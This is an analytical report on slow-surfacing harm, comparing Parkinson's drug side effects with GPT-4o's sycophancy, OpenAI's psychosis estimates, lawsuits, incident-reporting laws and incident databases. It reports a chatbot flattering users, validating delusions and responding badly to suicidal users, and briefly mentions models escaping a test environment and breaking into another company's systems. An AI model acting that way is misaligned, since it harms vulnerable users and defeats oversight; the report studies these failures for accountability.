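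An earlier Swiss study of 64 patients and their caregivers found the opposite, that caregivers reported more compulsive sexual behaviour than patients did. Staubo and colleagues suggest that the difference might be due to greater awareness of the problem or to their own patients' shorter illness. Their sample may also have been unusual, because patients chose their own caregivers for the study and fewer than half of the 100 patients had usable caregiver data.

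### Asking directly

Doctors and the researchers running drug trials had relied largely on patients to bring up side effects themselves. Researchers at two French hospitals tested how well this worked in 203 Parkinson's patients. They first asked, "Have you noticed any unpleasant effects of your medications during the previous week?" Then they went through a list of more than 30 problems the patients might have had that same week.

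In answer to the open question, 42% of patients mentioned at least one problem, but every patient did after hearing the list. Patients had volunteered only 7% of the problems they reported from the list. The researchers could be confident that patients volunteered nausea, constipation, dry mouth and daytime sleepiness at a rate above zero, but not that they did so for impulse-control disorders.

The 7% figure exaggerates how much patients were leaving out, because the open-ended question was about effects of medication, while the list also picked up unrelated problems. Of 52 stroke patients who answered the same questions, 90% had at least one problem on the list, although it was designed for Parkinson's drugs. The researchers judged that only about half of the Parkinson's patients' problems could plausibly have come from those drugs. Even if every problem patients volunteered was in that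 half, they would have mentioned only about 14% of it.

National reporting schemes have an even greater problem, because someone has to suspect the drug and then file a report. *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling* (Scavone, Stelitano and colleagues, 2019) found 94 reports of suspected drug-related gambling disorder in all of Italy between January 2002 and July 2018, or fewer than six a year, and some of these involved drugs other than dopamine agonists. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey that asked people with Parkinson's about specific behaviours, found that 4.2% had a gambling problem. At that rate, a group of only 2,240 patients would include 94 with a gambling problem.

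Even asking people directly produces different rates. About 45% of the people in the PRISM survey had at least one impulse-control behaviour, but the list included binge eating and excessive attention to hobbies. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a study of 90 patients in southern Brazil, found symptoms in 46.6% with a short screening questionnaire. Both figures are more than three times the Spanish rate of 12.7%, which came from a longer questionnaire that also rates severity. To learn whether a problem is growing, researchers therefore need to ask the same questions in the same way each time.

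### Two kinds of late discovery

In the terms used for chatbot harm, recognition comes late in untreated psychosis because the person may not know that anything is wrong. With dopamine agonists, recognition may come early and attribution late. A patient who has gambled away his savings usually knows that something is wrong, but he may not know that his medication contributed.

There is some evidence that these patients do not lack insight in general. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* compared 17 patients who had an active impulse-control disorder with 17 who did not. Those with the disorder were at least as self-aware as those without it. A modest difference could easily be missed in such small groups, but the result fits the idea that patients see what they are doing and attribute it to the wrong cause.

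The remedies differ too. The TIPS campaign taught people to recognise psychosis, but a gambler's wife can already recognise gambling and needs to know that a Parkinson's drug can cause it. In England, NICE's *Quality statement 2*, part of a national care standard, measures how many patients receive written information about impulse-control disorders when they start treatment. A leaflet can help, but the patient may have forgotten it by the time the behaviour begins, so the doctor has to ask about such behaviour again at later appointments.

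Warnings have not ended the problem. After more recent coverage by the BBC and Sky News, the chief safety officer of Britain's medicines regulator said it would consider whether it needed to do more to raise awareness, according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's*. The regulator also encouraged patients and health professionals to report suspected side effects. A similar scheme for AI would also depend on users who already suspected that the chatbot was causing harm.

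Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a behaviour can reduce or stop the drug, under supervision, and see whether the behaviour stops. If it returns when the patient takes the drug again, the drug is more likely to be the cause. The French researchers had no such information, so they could not classify any side effect as more than plausibly related to a drug. The test is harder to interpret with chatbots, because a user who stops using one during a psychotic episode often starts medication and begins to sleep again in the same week.

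## GPT-4o: the behaviour was found in days, the harm over months

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users excessively. The company had recognised the problem within three days of starting the release. It did not publicly admit until August that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions and emotional dependency, and people were still suing over the model in the summer of 2026.

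Most of the dates come from three sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), written for The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helped bring seven of the lawsuits, gives the launch date and the plaintiffs' allegations.

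| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | Executives receive puzzling emails from enthusiastic users; late in the month, OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, dies by suicide |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the next update, known as HH |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to replace HH with GG |
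| By early July 2025 | News outlets are reporting users' delusions |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o has missed signs of delusion |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June–July 2026 | Further suits, including one over a death in June 2025 |
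| 16 October 2026 | Three more suits, one over a death in April 2026 |

### Why the tests missed it

To make an update, OpenAI first trains the model on good responses written by people or by other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

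A small change in the weights can be enough to give a flattering reply a higher score than a frank one. Suppose that the frank reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and pleases 60% of users, while the flattering one scores 0.75 and pleases 80%. The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering reply overtakes it once user approval makes up more than a fifth of the total score. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

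Before the release, OpenAI ran several checks, including an A/B test, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
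| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt right in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

User ratings helped train the model to give agreeable answers, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. A test like that can't catch a fault that people enjoy. Counting how often they return doesn't help either, because someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also returns every day. OpenAI did not call the A/B test a safety test, but it let users' approval outweigh the testers' doubts, and so in practice treated that approval as evidence that the update was safe to release.

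It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI had identified the fault by then. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem informally and nobody recorded it in the review. If the employees are right, OpenAI discovered the behaviour before the release and failed to act on it. It could also have had a proper test, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

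### A fault anyone could see

OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model was supporting outright delusions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

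The person who proposed the cafe already knew it was a bad idea, and one screenshot was enough to show the fault to other people. Nobody had to be harmed or recover from a delusion first. The users in the A/B test had less reason to object, since most were presumably asking about their own ideas. User feedback can therefore expose a problem quickly if users dislike it or find it ridiculous.

The quick rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI described the restored version, known as GG, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

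HH was in use for at most about five days. Adam Raine died before its release, and Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi eight days after the rollback began, so HH cannot explain either case. If a version of GPT-4o contributed to the cluster of onset dates in 2025, GG is a better candidate, because it was the default for most of April and again after the rollback.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After returning to an older version, OpenAI still had no routine way of finding out what happened to people over weeks of conversation.

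### Piecing together the harm

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives received emails from delighted people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A customer service team that sorts messages into complaints and compliments would have filed these as compliments. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that this had brought the new behaviour to the company's attention.

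OpenAI also held the conversations, which doctors and relatives usually saw late or not at all. But its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI could have counted warning signs across a sample of conversations without contacting anyone. Privacy is a reasonable objection, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not want anyone at the company to read, but OpenAI was already scanning conversations for other purposes.

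In autumn 2024 the company's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The new, more humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this is weak evidence that heavy use does harm. An average would also barely change if one participant in a thousand became deluded.

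News outlets then reported cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to an early report, Kashmir Hill's Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Landymore noted in *Delusional Thinking* that OpenAI gave the press the same prepared reply for more than a month as such reports accumulated. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Some employees told him afterwards about difficult experiences in their own families.

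On 4 August, OpenAI publicly admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that there had been instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This was more than four months after the emails and almost 15 months after the launch. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. The reporters were looking for such cases, so the figure cannot show how common they were.

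Some people at OpenAI had foreseen the danger much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company that expects harm still doesn't know whether it is happening or how many people are affected, but it has a reason to look.

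The plaintiffs in the seven lawsuits allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before Google's Gemini, and released it despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If that is correct, late discovery cannot fully explain the months of delay in acknowledging the harm.

### What the 0.07% estimate measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble.

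| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A person can appear in more than one row, so adding the percentages could count some people more than once. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

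To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and had outside clinicians review them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Heidecke's team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare, and that a system sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag some harmless ones.

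At these rates, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If 20 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users will pick out 18 people correctly and 50 by mistake. It would report a rate of about 0.07% when the true rate is 0.02%. A detector that wrongly flags no one but misses three out of four cases would also report 0.07% when the true rate is 0.28%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

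The figure also covers a single week. Over a year, the share would still be about 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but could be as high as 3.6% if different people did each week. The yearly share is probably somewhere between, since an episode of mania or psychosis often lasts longer than a week.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The 0.07% would include someone whose psychosis began years before they opened an account, and someone whom ChatGPT had persuaded to see a doctor. It might miss someone with a calm, well-organised delusion. Heidecke's team also did the analysis after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, so the estimate can't show how many users were in trouble in the spring, when most of them were using GPT-4o.

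OpenAI may have better evidence about cause in its own records. If it assigned users to versions at random in its A/B tests, it could apply the same detector to those old conversations and compare signs of mania between the groups. Random assignment would deal with the objection that people who were already ill talk to chatbots more, though with so few users in each test, OpenAI might find too few cases to compare. The October estimates include no such comparison.

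Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's automated grading rated the updated model 92% compliant on a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations, compared with 27% for the GPT-5 of mid-August. So GPT-5 was still failing most of these tests when it replaced GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had already called it an improvement. Better replies should help people, but the company did not measure whether fewer people became ill.

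### From harm to lawsuit

The Raine family's suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The seven suits of 6 November followed, on behalf of four people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide and three survivors, including Brooks. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputation and debt among the survivors' alleged harms. Fortune (2025) reports the claim that some of the seven had no earlier mental health problems.

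In four cases, the date of the alleged harm is known well enough to calculate how much time passed before a lawsuit was filed. The intervals below run from the person's death or, for Brooks, from the date by which he had given up his delusion.

| Person | Alleged harm | Lawsuit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Death, 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusion, over by 24 May 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 166 days |
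| Christian Faith Madison, 29 | Death, June 2025 | June 2026 | About 12 months |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Death, late April 2026 | 16 October 2026 | Just under 6 months |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* gives the date of Raine's death. Harrison Dupré (2026), writing for Futurism, describes the Madison suit, which alleges that GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions. She started using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024, and her family sued about 18 months later. The public learned of the suit only in July 2026, when a local news outlet reported it.

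These intervals measure the time to a lawsuit, which can be much longer than discovery latency. Brooks blamed ChatGPT as soon as his delusion ended but took more than five months to sue. The Habib family needed time to find out what had happened. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias's father suspected something was wrong as soon as he watched a final video his son had made. The Lebanese police began to examine the boy's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months, while OpenAI had records of the conversations throughout.

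The harm alleged in the other recent suits is harder to date. A Canadian mother sued on 11 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). At the start of July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes his complaint as reportedly the first to focus on disabled users. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib suit together with those of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering, but the announcement does not say when they became ill.

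Four intervals are too few to establish a typical delay, and they probably understate it because families who take longer to sue are not yet in the data (right truncation). Lawsuits will also over-represent deaths, which have clear dates and leave relatives who want an explanation. Someone whose marriage ended while they believed a chatbot loved them has less reason to call a lawyer and may not think of the loss as an injury.

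The number of suits is no better a measure of how much harm is occurring, because a jump in filings can reflect when lawyers were ready. Harrison Dupré counted more than two dozen suits by July 2026, and Focal News reports 33 in the coordinated California proceeding by December. Two legal organisations filed seven of the suits on one day. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect a number of new cases.

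Mathias Habib's family alleges that he began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app, so a newer model must have been answering him by then. If the allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not end the problem.

### OpenAI's defence and its later changes

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had misused ChatGPT. In the coordinated cases, it maintains that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability law.

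Suicidal thoughts that predate a chatbot's use, like earlier psychosis, do not rule out harm from the chatbot, and ChatGPT could have failed seriously despite the 100 referrals. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. LexisNexis quotes OpenAI's objection that the family used selective portions of the chats. OpenAI gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders cannot judge which side has described them more fairly.

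OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks in August 2025. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company now searches conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, 17 months after releasing GPT-4o, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

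Pressure to please users nevertheless continued. When GPT-5 arrived in August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it within 24 hours because paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. About two weeks after publishing its estimates of psychosis and attachment, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people.

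Preferring a warm chatbot isn't a sign of psychological harm, and some of those customers wanted GPT-4o for creative writing. But the people most attached to a model will protest most when it disappears, whether or not it is good for them. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time of its final retirement. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Software developers kept access to the model.

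The change most relevant to slow harm came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, this and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI limited this work to those two dangers, so a user who comes to believe, over months of friendly conversation, that they have discovered a new kind of mathematics would not necessarily trigger a note.

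## Incident-reporting laws and databases: when the clock starts

When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, no AI law in Europe, California or New York required the company to tell a regulator. Lawmakers have since created several reporting requirements. Most give a company a fixed number of days to report an incident after learning of it. When psychological harm develops slowly, months can pass before the company learns of it.

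### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if they provide high-risk AI systems (Article 73) or the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, but it doesn't specify whether health includes mental health. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object that the definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

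Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will seldom apply to an ordinary chatbot. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Some regulated products also count, so the duty might apply to a chatbot sold as a medical device. It would not apply to a general assistant that someone talks to about the nature of reality.

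The start date has also moved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gives August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected.

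According to Latvijas Banka, the reporting duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the amended law, *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but the reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. The practical result is probably the same, because no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

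Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. A company has 15 days to report serious harm to health, which in the code explicitly includes mental health, from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough, even without proof. The code also asks companies to look for incidents in news reports and on social media, and to tell users how to report them.

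At least one company has used this channel. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report that OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But a break-in is much easier to report than a delusion, because it has a date and a victim with engineers who can spot it.

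### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report one. The definition excludes nearly all psychological harm. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury, as well as models that dangerously deceive their developer and harm from catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Because separate cases of psychosis are not a single incident, a developer would probably not have to report them even if its chatbot contributed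 to 5,000.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. In the bill the legislature passed in 2025, the clock starts when the developer learns of an incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. New York has since amended the law to follow California's more closely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a handful of developers and do not require the reports to be made public. They also describe the laws as limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, so New York's shorter deadline does not apply to other harms.

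SB 243, another California law, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may fit that description. As signed in October 2025, the law requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made. They do not have to report injuries, so the law sets no deadline that starts with one. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

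| Rule | Does it cover psychological harm? | What starts the deadline? | Who must know? | Can users or relatives report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, but only from high-risk systems | Finding a likely causal link; at most 15 days from awareness | The provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system | They can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act |
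| EU, Article 55 and the code | Yes, if serious | Awareness of the model's involvement (15 days) | The developer | Yes, the code asks developers to offer a channel |
| California, SB 53 | Almost never | Discovery of the incident (15 days) | The developer | Yes, but only critical safety incidents |
| California, SB 243 | Mainly suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Nothing; the report is annual | Nobody has to know of an injury | No, but an injured person can sue |
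| New York, RAISE Act | Almost never | Learning of the incident (72 hours) | The developer | The 2025 bill gives them no channel |

### One hospital stay under five rules

In a hypothetical case, a man uses a general-purpose chatbot in 2028, when all five rules should be in force. The chatbot's developer is large enough for the European and American rules to apply.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Days from the start |
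|---|---|---|
| 10 January | He begins to cancel family visits so that he can talk to the chatbot | 0 |
| 10 September | After eight months of withdrawal, a hospital admits him with psychosis | 244 |
| 20 November | His sister finds the messages, in which the chatbot agreed that his family was plotting against him | 315 |
| 1 December | She writes to the developer | 326 |
| 16 December | The developer's 15 days under the EU code run out | 341 |

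For the first eight months, nobody has a duty to report, because withdrawing from relatives is not an incident under any of these rules. The hospital stay probably makes the case a serious incident under the EU code. But the code places no duty on the hospital, and the developer may not learn of the admission until the sister writes. A report on 16 December would be on time, although that is 97 days after the man entered hospital and more than 11 months after he began to withdraw.

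Even the sister's message might not start the clock. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI about his delusion and got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. If a support agent misunderstands the sister in the same way, the developer could argue that it was not yet aware of an incident. The developer might also have had the information much sooner, if the man typed that he was in hospital on 12 September and an automated safety tool flagged the message without any employee reading it.

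The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka notes that the draft explains when a provider becomes aware of an incident and how to assess causality. But it covers high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate reporting template.

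A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason not to look for incidents. The EU tries to counter this by requiring companies to monitor their products after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data. A company could search conversations for suicidal plans, ignore delusions, and still say it was monitoring.

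The other four rules produce no report about the man. His chatbot is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply, and one person's psychosis is not a critical safety incident under California or New York law. Under SB 243, he would be missing from the annual figures if he never mentioned suicide. If he did, each referral to a crisis line would add one to the operator's total, but nothing would connect it to his hospital stay.

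### What the press reports, and when

Without a legal duty to report, most cases become public through journalists. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles, which editors check. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news stories.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long incidents took to reach the first of these databases. For 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025, the mean delay between the event and the report was 170 days. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), the median delay after 2021 was one day.

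The mean delay for vehicle incidents was ten times the mean for deepfakes, which was 17 days. A ratio of 170 would overstate the difference, because a few very late reports can raise a mean, as a few very long waits did with untreated psychosis. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a typical vehicle incident took weeks to appear, not months. Follow-up articles may account for some of the longest delays, since newspapers often return to a crash years later.

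Car crashes and fake videos have dates from which to measure a delay. But an editor recording the imaginary man's case would probably date it to his hospital admission or a later lawsuit, so the database would show a much shorter delay than his family experienced.

The researchers also checked whether press-based counts rise and fall with the actual number of collisions. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, which gives a much more complete record. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the incident database never listed more than four vehicle incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions.

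The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so one count accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. If late reporting were the main problem, shifting one count by a few months should make the two correlate strongly. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

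Media coverage can raise the number of recorded incidents while actual incidents fall. When the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, the average number of incidents in the database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database includes incidents outside California and was never meant to list every minor collision. But crashes happen on public roads, often in front of witnesses, and counts based on press reports are unlikely to be more complete for harm that occurs in private conversations.

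### Correcting for late reports

Right truncation makes recent months look safer than they were. Epidemiologists deal with this by nowcasting, which means estimating the current number of cases from an incomplete count. A simple version has three steps:

1. Measure how long past cases took to arrive.
2. Work out what share usually arrives within one month, two months and so on.
3. Divide each recent month's count by the share that should have arrived by now.

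In the earlier example of a chatbot that harms 100 people every month, a researcher on 30 June has 40 reports for May and 20 for June. If past delays show that 40% of May's reports and 20% of June's should have arrived by then, the researcher can estimate each month's total by dividing 40 by 0.4 and 20 by 0.2. Both estimates are 100, so the apparent improvement in June is due to reporting delays.

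Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of their deepfake series for late reports, because 97.7% of incidents after 2021 had been reported within four months. They multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. For autonomous vehicles, where reports came in more slowly, they corrected the last six months.

Nowcasting works only if new cases are reported as quickly as old ones were. If a newspaper story prompts 40 of the 100 people harmed in June to report immediately, the correction still multiplies early reports by five, giving 200, and harm seems to have doubled. Abraham and colleagues recommend models that let delays change over time, but a researcher would still need to notice the change before the late reports had arrived. Nowcasting also misses people who never report. If half of those harmed never do, the corrected count will be half the true number.

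The researchers also excluded as invalid any reports dated before the event or more than five years after it. Such exclusions typically removed 8% to 13% of records. A five-year limit is sensible for catching errors in a news database, but it would also discard any chatbot harms that take as long to come to light as some domestic abuse does. Chatbots like ChatGPT are too new to have produced such delays, so any correction based on past reports will not account for them.

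### Six cases and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with an estimate of how often American users privately sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
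| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The estimate begins with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers assumed that this rate held for all chatbots, which they estimated had 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. That gives about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The researchers also assumed, based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, that the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 8% over the two years.

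Dividing the six individual cases by the 4 million conversations would not give a reporting rate, because most bad responses do not lead to an injury and one person may have many such conversations. The 4 million could also be far too high, because OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations and the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there were 40,000 such conversations in 2025, and the database contains six individual cases.

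The databases also give a misleading picture of whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Entries rose from two to 12, while the estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The total number of bad conversations still rose by two-thirds, according to the estimates, because so many more people were using chatbots. Allowing for rough margins of error, the researchers gave only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while each conversation became safer.

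Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were summaries covering many people. One summary was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Two of the summaries raised the database's estimate of harms for the year from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. A single company disclosure can therefore affect the count far more than all the individual cases combined.

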